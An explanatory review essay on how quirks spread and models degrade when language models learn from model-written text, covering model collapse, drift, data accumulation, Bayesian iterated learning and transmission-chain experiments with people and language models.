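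The experiment didn't isolate drift, because Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns the best one at the end. This is a strong form of sharpening, so one would expect a shift towards probable text even with unlimited samples. But models can deteriorate without sharpening. When Le repeated the experiment at temperature 1 and without human prompts, the perplexity of models trained only on model text still rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations.

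### Replacing data or adding to it

These experiments discarded most or all of the human text after one generation, which developers do not do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared that procedure with one that keeps everything. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a large set of simple children's stories written by GPT models, and generated an equally large set from each model. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories rose with every generation, and it rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When they added the new stories to the old ones and trained a fresh model on the whole pool, the error stayed level or fell. The pool's larger size explains only part of this difference, because models trained on an equally large set of purely new stories still got worse, though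 more slowly.

The same arithmetic applies to the rate of a quirk. Under replacement, each generation adds about p(1 − p)/N to the variance, so after a hundred generations the total is about a hundred times that. Under accumulation, the i-th batch is one part in i of the pool and adds p(1 − p)/(N × i²). Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total variance stays below 1.65 × p(1 − p)/N, however many generations follow. Accumulation therefore keeps a quirk close to its rate in the first batch, and the original text remains available to every later model.

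This protection may depend on unsharpened sampling. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026), by Benati, Londei and colleagues, trained a small language model on novels by Agatha Christie and Anthony Trollope, keeping all earlier data in each round of training. The model's error barely grew when text was sampled at temperature 1, but grew about 90 times as fast at 0.7. This conflicts with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' earlier finding that accumulating data was harmless even at 0.3.

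The two-option model suggests one reason why. If ten equal batches written at temperature 0.8 are added to an original batch with a 60/40 split, the pool reaches about 66/34, compared with 98/2 if each batch replaces the last. The shift is easy to miss in a short experiment, but it continues because each new batch favours the more common option slightly more than the pool it came from. The choice of texts may also matter, since the children's stories by GPT models were predictable to begin with, while Benati and colleagues tested their model on novels by other authors.

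In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that accumulating data can keep a sequence of models close to the truth under standard smoothness conditions, even as the human share of the data shrinks towards zero. They also construct families of models for which those conditions fail. In one of these, the first model is excellent but the second may be badly wrong, even though all the original data is still in the training set.

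Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact criterion for a simpler case, in which each model is a bell curve fitted to a pool of unlabelled human and generated data. For each round, they multiply the human share of the new batch by that batch's share of the whole pool. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if these products add up to infinity over all rounds. With equal batches, a constant human share of 1% is enough. So is a share that shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the round number, but one that shrinks like 1/√t is not. But convergence can be extremely slow. Once generated data make up more than half of each batch, the estimate of the average improves more slowly than it would with human data alone, and the delay grows without limit as the generated share approaches 100%.

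If drift were the only force, a steady supply of human text would eventually bring every quirk back to its human rate, even if nobody could tell which text was human. Quirks that keep growing despite this supply must have a directional cause, such as sharpening, the learner's biases or selection.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still argue that collapse is inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, is generally irreversible, and can occur with even a small share of synthetic data. In other recent work, the outcome depends on where the text comes from. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which analyses networks of models that learn from each other, a model trained entirely on another model's output does not collapse if that other model draws only on stable sources. Xie and Hu's strongest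 claim is well supported for models that repeatedly replace their data with their own output, but it is much less convincing when developers keep their human text and add more.

### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern the average error on real data, which must rise catastrophically, rise at all, or rise without limit, depending on the definition. Four concern the distribution the model has learned: its variety shrinks towards zero, whole categories of the original data vanish or blur together, the tail of rare cases disappears, or the model begins to produce things that the real data would never contain. The eighth defines collapse as a change in how quickly a model improves as it gets more data.

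The same result can count as collapse under some of these definitions but not others. In an earlier study of image models, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The study called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who required the error to keep growing, cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment, where the error rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That result counts as collapse if the definition is the appearance of strange new text, but not if it is unlimited decline.

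Under drift, the average of many runs can stay exactly where it began while every individual run loses nearly all its variety. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what happens in a single run, since a developer trains only one sequence of models. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that two simple statistical models collapse in practically every run unless the data are kept or grow fast enough.

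### Why diversity scores do not identify the growing quirk

None of the eight definitions specifies which word or construction should become more common. Error and diversity scores combine thousands of choices into one number, which is usually the same whichever option becomes dominant. Suppose a model chooses a dash 60% of the time and a comma 40%. The entropy of that choice falls from 0.97 to about 0.14 bits if either option rises to 98%. If the split reverses to 40/60, the entropy doesn't change, although the model uses the dash a third less often.

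Different measures of diversity can also give conflicting results. In Shi, Wu and colleagues' *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), image models trained repeatedly on their own pictures produced increasingly tight clusters of similar images. Entropy dropped sharply but the overall range of the images stayed fairly stable, so a researcher who measured only the range would have missed the change. The text equivalent would be a model that still writes on every subject but opens each answer in one of a few ways.

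A falling score can be a sign that some habits are crowding out others. To find out which habits are spreading, a researcher has to count particular features in each generation, then rerun the whole sequence several times to see whether the same features become more common.

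## How can a weak bias in the learner become a strong habit?

If a quirk grows in every run, something other than drift must be causing it, and the cause can be a bias in the learner. Two models trained on the same 3,000 answers can end up with different habits because each learns some patterns more easily than others. Such a difference may be too small to notice after one round of training and still determine the model's habits after ten.

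In the 2000s, linguists and psychologists worked out how this can happen while studying why human languages have so much in common. They call the process iterated learning, which means learning from someone who learned in the same way (Smith, 2025, *Iterated Learning*). The first experiments date from 1932, when the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people redraw a picture from memory and showed each drawing to the next person. After 20 rounds, an owl had become a cat (Chazelle and Wang, 2016, *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*).

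### Samplers and maximisers

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyse the process mathematically. A learner sees some data d, such as a set of sentences, and considers several hypotheses h about the language that produced them. Each hypothesis has a prior probability P(h), which the learner assigns before seeing any data, and a likelihood P(d | h), the chance that it would produce exactly these data. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior probability:

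P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

The learner adopts one hypothesis and uses it to produce new data. The next learner starts from the same prior and sees only that data.

Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. It need not be a conscious belief or an inborn rule of grammar. Limits on memory, experience with other subjects and the learning method all contribute to it. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the combined effect of its architecture, training procedure and pretrained weights.

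The outcome depends on how learners choose a single hypothesis from the posterior. A sampler adopts each hypothesis with a chance equal to its posterior probability, while a maximiser always adopts the most probable one. This choice is separate from the temperature at which a language model generates text. For example, a maximiser may adopt the hypothesis "80% of answers have the quirk" and then produce varied answers, with the quirk in 80% of them.

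Samplers converge on the prior, whatever the first learner saw. To see why, suppose that the hypotheses in one generation already occur as often as the prior predicts. The data d then appear with probability P(d), and the chance that the next learner adopts h, summed over all possible data, is

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h).

The last step works because the probabilities of all the data that h could produce add up to one. So once the distribution of hypotheses matches the prior, it stays there. Other starting distributions also converge to the prior, as long as learners can sometimes get from any hypothesis to any other, and the remaining distance shrinks by a roughly constant factor each generation. The first learner's data enter the process only once, but the prior affects every generation.

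### A worked example

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about how often a quirk appears. Under hypothesis A, an answer contains the quirk with probability 0.8, and under B, with probability 0.2. Every learner starts with a prior of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, then sees two answers written by its predecessor.

| Answers with the quirk | Chance if the predecessor holds A | Chance if the predecessor holds B | Posterior probability of A |
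|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.960 |
| One | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.600 |
| None | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.086 |

A sampler whose predecessor held A switches to B with probability

0.64 × 0.040 + 0.32 × 0.400 + 0.04 × 0.914 = 0.190.

A sampler whose predecessor held B switches to A with probability

0.04 × 0.960 + 0.32 × 0.600 + 0.64 × 0.086 = 0.285.

In the long run, switches to A are as common as switches away from it, so the share of learners who hold A is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.190), or 60%, which is the prior.

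A maximiser adopts A after seeing one or two answers with the quirk, and B after seeing none. It switches from A to B with probability 0.04 and from B to A with probability 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. The long-run share of A is therefore 0.36 / 0.40, or 90%. The quirk then appears in 74% of answers, compared with 56% in a chain of samplers.

The difference between samplers and maximisers comes entirely from ambiguous data. One quirk in two answers fits both hypotheses equally well. In that case, samplers choose A 60% of the time and maximisers always do. The size of the preference therefore hardly matters for maximisers. Any prior for A from just above 0.5 to about 0.94 gives the same 90%. Griffiths and Kalish prove a similar result for a choice between two languages.

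But maximising does not always exaggerate a bias. If each learner sees three answers instead of two, a tie is impossible, and a prior of 0.6 is too weak to overrule the majority. Maximisers then settle at 50% A, below the samplers' 60%. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, also conclude that weak biases can have strong effects and that strong biases can have weak effects.

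Some learners fall between the two extremes. For example, a learner might square the posterior probabilities and rescale them before sampling, which favours the leading hypothesis without always choosing it. In the two-answer example, the long-run share of A is then 66%.

These percentages describe many chains, or one chain over a very long time. No learner holds a 60/40 mixture of A and B. In a single chain, the quirk's rate jumps between 20% and 80%, so a developer with only one line of models could see the rate quadruple in one generation and drop back several generations later.

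### Why a small sample favours regular habits

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths use maximisers in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007) to argue that a strong pattern shared by all languages need not reflect a strong inborn constraint. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths work through a small case in which a language has four meanings and each meaning belongs to one of four classes, much as English verbs belong to groups that form the past tense in different ways. Of the 256 possible languages, four are completely regular because all their meanings belong to the same class.

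The learners have only a slight preference for regularity. Each completely regular language is 1.7 times as probable in the prior as a language with four different classes, and the four regular languages together have a prior probability of 2.3%. Each learner sees a few examples, 5% of them wrong, and adopts the most probable language. The learners end up speaking a completely regular language 58% of the time with ten examples per generation, 70% with six, and 84% with three. Learners that instead picked a language at random, in proportion to its probability given the examples, would speak a regular one 2.3% of the time in all three cases.

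Researchers call this limit on the data the bottleneck. A regular rule survives it if the learner sees a single example, because that example also covers the other meanings, but an irregular form survives only if the learner sees that very form. In a second simulation, Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more frequent than others, and the frequent ones more often had irregular forms. They compare this with English, where the ten most common verbs all have irregular past tenses.

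Kirby's lecture on this work, *Innateness and culture*, shows that the final share of regular languages is about the same whether learners' prior preference for them is strong or weak, provided that learners maximise. In that case, a habit's strength after many generations is a poor guide to the strength of the bias behind it.

If language models learn in a similar way, a habit that applies everywhere, such as opening every answer with praise, should survive small samples better than one confined to a rare kind of question. A model can learn the general habit from almost any answer, but it can learn the narrower one only from answers to that kind of question.

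### Experiments with people

An experiment on function learning shows how completely a shared bias can replace the original data. Chazelle and Wang cite it as evidence that people expect two quantities to rise together. Psychologists arranged 288 students in 32 chains of nine and had them learn how the length of one bar predicted the height of another. Each student trained on 50 examples, then made 50 predictions without feedback, which became the next student's training examples. The first student in each chain saw a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs.

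In 28 of the 32 chains, the predictions converged on a rising line. These were all eight chains that started with one and 20 of the 24 that started with something else. Three chains settled on a falling line and one never settled. Samplers whose prior strongly favours rising lines but allows falling ones should produce a few exceptions, though 32 chains are too few to measure the prior exactly.

Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, studied how often people choose one of two words for the same thing, which is closer to a verbal quirk. They first tested a single generation of thirty students, who saw six unfamiliar objects ten times each. Each object had two invented names, and the rarer name appeared zero to five times out of ten, depending on the object. The students then chose a name for each object ten times.

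On average, the 30 students reproduced the frequencies they had seen quite closely. They used names that had appeared one, two, three, four and five times an average of 0.9, 1.6, 3.6, 4.7 and 5 times, respectively. Only six students used a single name for every object. From these results alone, people would appear to copy word frequencies without any bias.

Reali and Griffiths then ran the same task with 50 new students in ten chains of five, with each student learning from the choices of the one before. By the fourth generation, every object had only one name in every chain. Drift alone would be too slow to do this. With ten examples per generation, drift removes about a tenth of the variability each time, so on average about two thirds would remain after four generations.

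A control experiment confirmed that the procedure doesn't create regularity by itself. Another 50 people, again in ten chains, watched ten coin flips and predicted ten more. The first person in each chain saw a 9-to-1 split, which the experimenter produced by secretly switching to a two-headed or two-tailed coin. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved back towards an even split, as expected from people who believe coins are fair. In the tenth, the first person predicted ten tails and the others made similarly extreme predictions.

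Reali and Griffiths describe the word experiment as a weak bias with strong effects, but the bias is weak only in the sense that it barely shows in one generation, because ten examples outweigh it. The prior that best fits their data puts most of its weight on rates close to 0% and 100%, which is a strong preference for using one name. The sampler model also fitted better than one in which each learner adopts a single best estimate, giving the next student's actual count an average probability of 0.41, compared with 0.30. The students therefore seem to have gradually returned to a strong preference they already had, rather than exaggerating a slight one.

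A growing quirk in a language model has the same two possible explanations. The model may be returning to a habit that its training data had temporarily suppressed, or repeated training may be pushing the quirk beyond what the model would do by default. A graph of the quirk's rising frequency can look the same in both cases.

Reali and Griffiths also link this theory to drift. They show that when each learner adopts a single best estimate of a word's frequency, iterated learning is mathematically the same as the Wright–Fisher model with mutation. Mutation corresponds to the learner's bias, which can bring back a word that chance has eliminated.

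### Language models as learners

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo et al., 2024) applies the theory to language models. Its theorem concerns a sequence of maximisers with the same prior, and adds an "interaction phase" in which a test or an evaluator rules out some hypotheses before each learner writes data for its successor. After enough generations, the learners' belief concentrates on one hypothesis, which is a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that remain.

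The proof relies on an analogy with expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that improves an estimate in repeated steps. With a large sample, the predecessor's hypothesis fits its data best on average. A successor therefore switches to another hypothesis only if its prior is high enough to make up for the worse fit. Each switch is to a hypothesis with a higher prior, and switching stops when no alternative has a high enough prior.

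The final hypothesis is not necessarily the one with the highest prior, although Ren and colleagues call the resulting amplification inevitable. Griffiths and Kalish note that expectation-maximisation can get stuck on a worse hypothesis when the options are separate rather than continuous. In the two-hypothesis example, a chain that starts with B and passes on thousands of answers would almost never leave B, because A's slightly higher prior cannot make up for its poor fit to so many answers. With small samples, the chain keeps switching between A and B. Ren and colleagues observe that very small and very large samples both slow convergence.

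The researchers tested the theory in three settings, two of which involved no training. In the first, a model saw examples of objects that did or did not switch on a light, stated a rule, and generated new examples from it. Another copy of the model then inferred a rule from those examples. Each of the five objects could be "on", "off" or "undetermined", so there were 243 possible rules. Over successive generations, the models' probabilities concentrated on very few of these rules, and faster at lower temperatures.

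The researchers introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding an instruction, such as to turn off the screen after the experiment. The screen's true status was "undetermined". When the examples contained little evidence against the bias, the probability of "screen: off" rose to nearly one at five of the six bias strengths tested. It rose more slowly when the evidence was stronger, as expected from Bayes' rule.

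Repeated copying also made the rules less accurate. With an older version of GPT-3.5, the final rule explained on average only 4.8 of the eight original examples. When a program checked candidate rules against those examples in each generation, the figure rose to 7.7. But checking for correctness doesn't filter out a quirk that leaves answers correct, and here both the biased and the unbiased rule fitted the examples. The planted bias became slightly more common with the check, appearing in 80% of final rules instead of 70%.

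In the second setting, a model invented 20 acronyms at a time after seeing 20 from the previous generation. The researchers counted an acronym as easy if it was also a common English word. In chains that started with 20% to 50% easy acronyms, the share of easy ones rose to between 93% and 98%. In chains that started with 10%, it rose to 44%. When the researchers passed on only hard acronyms, the final share of easy ones was between 22% and 50%, which was still an increase from three of the five starting points.

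These results show a consistent direction, which drift would not produce, but they don't establish that the bias grew beyond its original strength. If the model would write 95% easy acronyms without any examples, the chains merely returned to its default. Checking this requires measuring that default separately.

For the third test, Ren and colleagues actually trained a model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, in repeated rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote several responses to every prompt, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. The responses grew longer as training went on and became much longer than those of a model trained with conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also won more helpfulness comparisons against the model's starting version.

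The researchers then told the ranking model that it was laconic and preferred concise answers. Responses still grew longer, but more slowly, and remained about as helpful. A much stronger demand for brevity made them less helpful.

The test shows that a loop of this kind can make responses longer and that changing the evaluator can slow the growth. It is weaker evidence for a bias in the learner. The ranking model may have preferred long answers, and selection would then be enough to explain the growth. The comparison with conventional reinforcement learning doesn't separate these explanations, because that method also trains a model on its own responses. A better test would be to repeat the rounds with randomly ranked responses and check whether they still grew longer.

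### How well the theory fits trained models

Fine-tuning isn't exact Bayesian updating, and it is unclear whether its outcome is closer to sampling or maximising. The difference matters because only maximisers can turn a slight preference into a near-universal habit without any other cause. Griffiths and Kalish cite work that interprets standard neural network training as a form of maximising, and Ren and colleagues argue that models also maximise when they learn from examples in a prompt. But Griffiths and Kalish show that a learner who averages its predictions over all hypotheses produces the same sequence of data as a sampler. A model trained to predict text may be closer to this averaging learner when it continues a list of examples.

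Training can also depart from both ideals. In the experiment by Sumit and colleagues, training on the same answers a second time made the model's choices more one-sided. This resembles counting each piece of evidence twice in Bayesian inference, which no prior would justify. Ren and colleagues point out that developers also tend to stop fine-tuning before a model fits its data perfectly. Stopping early leaves more of the model's earlier tendencies in place.

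Sample size is a more serious limit. Chazelle and Wang note that convergence to the prior assumes each generation learns from the same amount of data, and they prove that slowly increasing that amount can preserve the original language indefinitely. In the two-hypothesis example, their formula implies that a chain starting with B would keep it with at least 90% probability in every later generation if the number of answers grew from 44 for the first learner to 70 for the tenth and 121 for the thousandth.

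Those numbers are tiny compared with the millions of examples in a modern fine-tuning set, so a mild bias is unlikely to override a habit that is clear in the data. It has more influence where the data are sparse or ambiguous, such as in an unusual kind of request that appears only a few times, or in a choice between two constructions that are almost equally common.

Mixing in human text also limits the bias, but does not always cancel it. Suppose one of the two answers in the two-hypothesis example always comes from people, who show the quirk 20% of the time, as under B. The long-run share of A falls from 60% to 40% for samplers and from 90% to 69% for maximisers, so most maximisers still adopt A.

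The assumption of a shared prior fits restarted training better than continued training, because continued training has no fixed prior to return to. Commercial developers also change the architecture, the pretraining data and the later training between releases. Ren and colleagues alternated different models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, in their prompting experiments and still found amplification. They conclude that the models only need biases in the same direction. Such a shared bias is plausible for a preference for common words, but less so for a quirk peculiar to one company's models.

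When learners have different biases, the outcome need not match their average prior. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports that in simulations by Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (*When Extremists Win*, 2018), the stronger biases in a mixed chain tend to prevail, though indirectly.

In the two-hypothesis example, suppose three quarters of the samplers give A a prior of 0.4, the rest give it 0.99, and each new learner is equally likely to be any of them. Most learners prefer B, and the average prior for A is 55%, but A's long-run share is 63%. A learner with the extreme prior adopts A 91% of the time even when its predecessor held B. The moderate learners mostly copy what they see, so they pass A on for a while before one drops it.

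By the same logic, one widely used model with a very strong habit could have an influence on a mixed line of models greater than its share of the training text. However, Smith lists the effects of mixed biases as an open question in the field, and adds that the outcome of iterated learning matches the prior exactly only in restricted cases.

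## Do texts passed from model to model move towards the same end point?

A folktale can stay recognisable for centuries even though no two tellers use the same words. Accurate copying is one possible reason. In the 1990s the anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed another, which Nicolas Claidière, Olivier Morin and others have since developed into cultural attraction theory. People rebuild a story each time they tell it, and because they share many interests and habits of thought, they tend to change it in similar ways. A teller who has heard a garbled version repairs it, perhaps without noticing. The tale therefore stays close to a familiar form, which Sperber calls an attractor, even if nobody copies it exactly.

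The two explanations differ over whether a quirk can return once it disappears. It cannot if models only copy, but if they also rebuild text in a preferred style, em dashes can return after a filter has removed every one. Researchers can look for such a preference in transmission chains, where models rewrite a text repeatedly without any training.

### What an attractor is

Researchers have used the word "attractor" loosely. *What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) distinguishes four meanings: a pattern in how individuals change what they receive, a point around which versions cluster, a version that becomes more common, and an equilibrium at which frequencies settle. These coincide in simple cases, but not always.

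Buskell shows this with Claidière and Sperber's model of smoking. Each new smoker picks an older one to learn from, then settles on a number of cigarettes a day, from 0 to 30, with a pull towards 5 or 25. If learners pick whom to copy at random, the population ends up clustered around 5 and 25. If they strongly prefer to copy people who smoke 10, it clusters around 10, although the pull towards 5 and 25 hasn't changed. In a line of language models, rewards and filters act like that preference and could spread a quirk that the models would otherwise drop. The pull is therefore easiest to measure in chains without selection.

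Saying that a text "moved to its attractor" doesn't explain why it ended up there. Sperber accepts this. In a passage that Buskell quotes, he calls an attractor an "abstract, statistical construct" and says that naming one is not a causal explanation. The explanation has to come from causes that researchers can identify without looking at the outcome. Buskell sorts these causes into the ways people reconstruct what they learn, their motives, and their surroundings. Morin's example of a motive is the Manchu braid, which the Qing dynasty imposed on all its subjects on pain of death. A historian can find that edict without knowing how many people wore the braid. Similarly, a lack of local clay in people's surroundings explains a lack of pots, and researchers can check the soil for clay without looking at the pots.

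This reply doesn't answer every objection. Buskell reports Alex Mesoudi's complaint that cultural attractor theory has few formal models, which leaves "attraction" a mostly qualitative term. In *Cultural Attractor Theory and Explanation* (2017), Buskell also finds the theory's explanatory aims unclear and recasts it as a theory of forces. Language models make Sperber's demand easier to meet, because an experimenter can change one suspected cause, such as the instruction or the fine-tuning, and check whether the end point changes.

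### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested this with six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral. They started from 20 texts by people (ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments). The three tasks were to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, and to continue it. Each output became the next input, for 50 steps. They ran every combination of model, task and text five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

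One starting text was an angry comment to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the writer was still ending the friendship, but politely, and complained of a "lack of empathy". After 50 rounds of writing a new text inspired by the previous one, the result was a meditation on authentic relationships. After 50 continuations, it was a eulogy for a dear friend.

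The team scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each combination of model, task and property, they then fitted a straight line through the 100 chains:

final = I + s × initial

Here I is the intercept and s is the slope. The end point is the value that this rule leaves unchanged. Setting final equal to initial gives

end point = I / (1 − s).

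The strength of attraction is 1 − s, where s is the slope. A slope of 1 means no attraction, because differences between starting texts remain in full. At a slope of 0, the predicted result doesn't depend on the starting value.

If reading difficulty is measured roughly in years of schooling, and I = 10 and s = 0.2, the end point is 10 / 0.8 = 12.5. A text that starts at 20 reaches 14 after 50 steps and 12.8 after 100. A text that starts at 5 reaches 11 and then 12.2. Each block of 50 steps closes 80% of the remaining gap, so the strength is 0.8. If every step closed the same fraction of the gap, a single rewrite would close only about 3% of it. For the text that starts at 20, the first rewrite would lower the difficulty by about a quarter of a school year, which is too little for a reader to notice.

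Strength in this sense measures how little a chain's final text depends on its starting text, not how closely the chains agree. If chains ended at random values between 5 and 20, regardless of where they began, the line would be flat, the strength would be 1 and the end point would still be 12.5. All 72 combinations of model, task and property had an end point by this definition, but a partial loss of the starting text's influence is enough to produce one.

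### What moved the end points

Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. The gap between continuing and rephrasing was about 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. A paraphrase has to keep the original's content, whereas a continuation only has to follow from it. Perez and colleagues tested this explanation by asking Llama3-8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction grew with the freedom allowed, except in text length. Stylistic habits should therefore emerge more readily in open-ended writing than in light editing.

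Of the four properties, toxicity was pulled most strongly towards an end point, with scores quickly falling to near zero. Positivity ended higher in chains that continued a text or took inspiration from it than in chains that rephrased it.

The end points differed between models. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B but longer with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral. The team's statistical comparison of these end points helps little in judging the difference, because its starting assumptions allow for gaps of only a few characters. When Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B alternated in the same chain, the end point was often between those of the two models.

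A model's first output can also be a poor predictor of later ones. For one starting text, Mistral-7B's first output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

Raising the temperature strengthened attraction when Llama3-8B rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued one. This is compatible with sharpened sampling, in which a low temperature makes a model choose its most probable options more often. Attraction strength here measures how much of the original text is lost, and more random wording makes that loss faster. Perez and colleagues similarly suggest that a higher temperature loosens the constraints of a strict task.

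Perez and colleagues came closest to meeting Sperber's demand when they compared models with and without fine-tuning, a cause that one can identify without looking at the final texts. They ran the same chains with two versions each of Mixtral and Llama3-70B, one only pretrained and the other also trained to follow instructions. The fine-tuned versions ended with shorter texts that were harder to read. They also pulled texts more strongly towards an end point for toxicity and less strongly for difficulty, though the end points for toxicity and positivity hardly moved. The researchers suggest that training pulls harder on toxicity because people agree strongly about it and much less about difficulty, but they didn't test this.

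### When one end point is not enough

Positivity scores from both Llama 3 models split into two peaks because some texts ended up positive and others negative, so a single end point can't describe them. Suppose half the chains end at +0.8 and half at −0.8, regardless of where they started. The formula then gives an end point of 0 with a strength of 1, although no chain ends near neutral. An average can mislead in the same way when a quirk is very common in some chains and absent from others.

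Change can also be abrupt. In one chain, Mistral-7B was continuing a text about making xiangqi, or Chinese chess, accessible to disabled players. The text ended with a few hashtags, and successive continuations added more. At step 14, their number jumped from 12 to 283. By step 45, the text consisted only of hashtags with short descriptions, such as one on "inclusive design philosophy scaling". Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before their main analysis, which was reasonable because a few enormous texts would have distorted the averages. But the hashtags were a stylistic habit that grew until it displaced everything else, and a straight line through the first and last values would have missed the jump.

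### What a summary keeps

A year earlier, *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) had used chains to study which details survive. The researchers gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT texts from five earlier experiments with people and asked it to summarise each text, then summarise the summary, for three steps in all. They ran five such chains per experiment.

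In its summaries, the model tended to keep the same kinds of content that people do. Details that fitted gender stereotypes survived better than those that contradicted them, and social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, survived better than information about the weather. In a story about a girl flying to Australia, unpleasant events survived better than pleasant ones. The model kept the risk of sprained ankles from a report on running shoes but dropped the detail about smell. In the fifth experiment, which was based on creation myths, it was more likely to keep negative details, social details and violations of biology, such as hairs that turn into spiders.

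Most of these results reflect which details the summaries kept, since summarizing mainly means cutting. In one result, though, the summaries changed the meaning. The flight story left open whether a man who takes an old woman's bag is helping her or robbing her, and the summaries mostly replaced such ambiguities with the more negative interpretation.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to the training text, which people with the same biases wrote and passed on. They also found that most of the change happened in the first summary and the text was broadly stable after that, so a single summary would have been nearly enough to detect the bias. The study ran only five chains per experiment and used one early model, so its findings are weak evidence about later chatbots.

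Negative details survived here, while toxicity vanished in the telephone game. These results are compatible because the toxicity score measures rude language, and a summary can mention a theft without using any.

### Newer models

Later experiments changed the design as well as the models, so they extend these two studies rather than replicate them. In the largest, *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) told Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass on the important parts of a message to the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps from each starting text.

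One experiment started with ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, which gave the same facts with different degrees of certainty. On a scale from 0 (heavily hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, they had all converged to around 4.4. The gap between the average scores of the five most hedged and the five most assertive versions fell from 3.06 points to 0.25, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.9 on the scale that Perez and colleagues use. Since the texts started on both sides of 4.4 and ended close together, this is good evidence of an attractor in the sense of a cluster point.

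A stylistic habit also grew in another experiment, which started with a text presenting three views on data privacy, each as something that people believe. Over 100 steps, the density of words such as "framework", "pillars" and "key principles" gradually rose by 74%. The original had no numbered lists or bullet points, but the final texts had an average of 1.1 such structures. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived. Shortening may explain part of the rise in density, because the words that remain make up a larger share of a shorter text, but it can't explain the new lists.

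The evidence on emotion is mixed. Angry, anxious and disgusted posts about leaving a job became less negative, and a language model classified only 4% of the final versions of these posts as disgusted and 61% as hopeful. Joyful and hopeful posts stayed near the top of the scale. This suggests a bias towards positivity, but in a companion experiment, mildly to strongly cheerful posts all became less cheerful, and one version ended up slightly negative. A pull towards a neutral tone fits more of these results, but it doesn't explain why joyful posts stayed joyful.

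The end point also depended on the instruction. After 100 steps of passing messages between agents, 96% of the anxious posts were still anxious. Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked the model to share the message with a human reader. After that single step, only 27% were anxious and 55% had become hopeful. Changing a few words in the prompt produced a very different result, so the 96% figure doesn't show how the model treats anxious posts in general.

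### Cycles instead of a single end point

Some chains alternate between two groups of similar wordings instead of settling on one text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. Each paraphrase came to resemble the one two steps earlier. On a measure where 1 means an exact match with the version two steps back, GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama3-70B scored 0.60. The pattern persisted when the researchers alternated prompts or switched between four models.

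Their setup favoured such cycles because at each step they generated ten paraphrases and passed on the most probable one. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, compared this kind of near-deterministic choice with random sampling. When a model always chose the most probable next word, chains soon fell into loops. One Qwen model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, models kept producing new sentences for much longer, often throughout the 50 steps. Sentences within paragraphs recurred word for word, but whole paragraphs rarely did.

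However, random sampling doesn't always keep a chain producing new forms. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked models to make a small change to a short computer program, 300 times in a row, at a temperature of 1. They accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87% of chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared, with different details filled in. A traditional method that replaces random pieces of the program didn't converge to a comparable degree. Repeated changes to such small programs therefore don't always return to the same forms, so the cause must lie in the models or in how the researchers used them.

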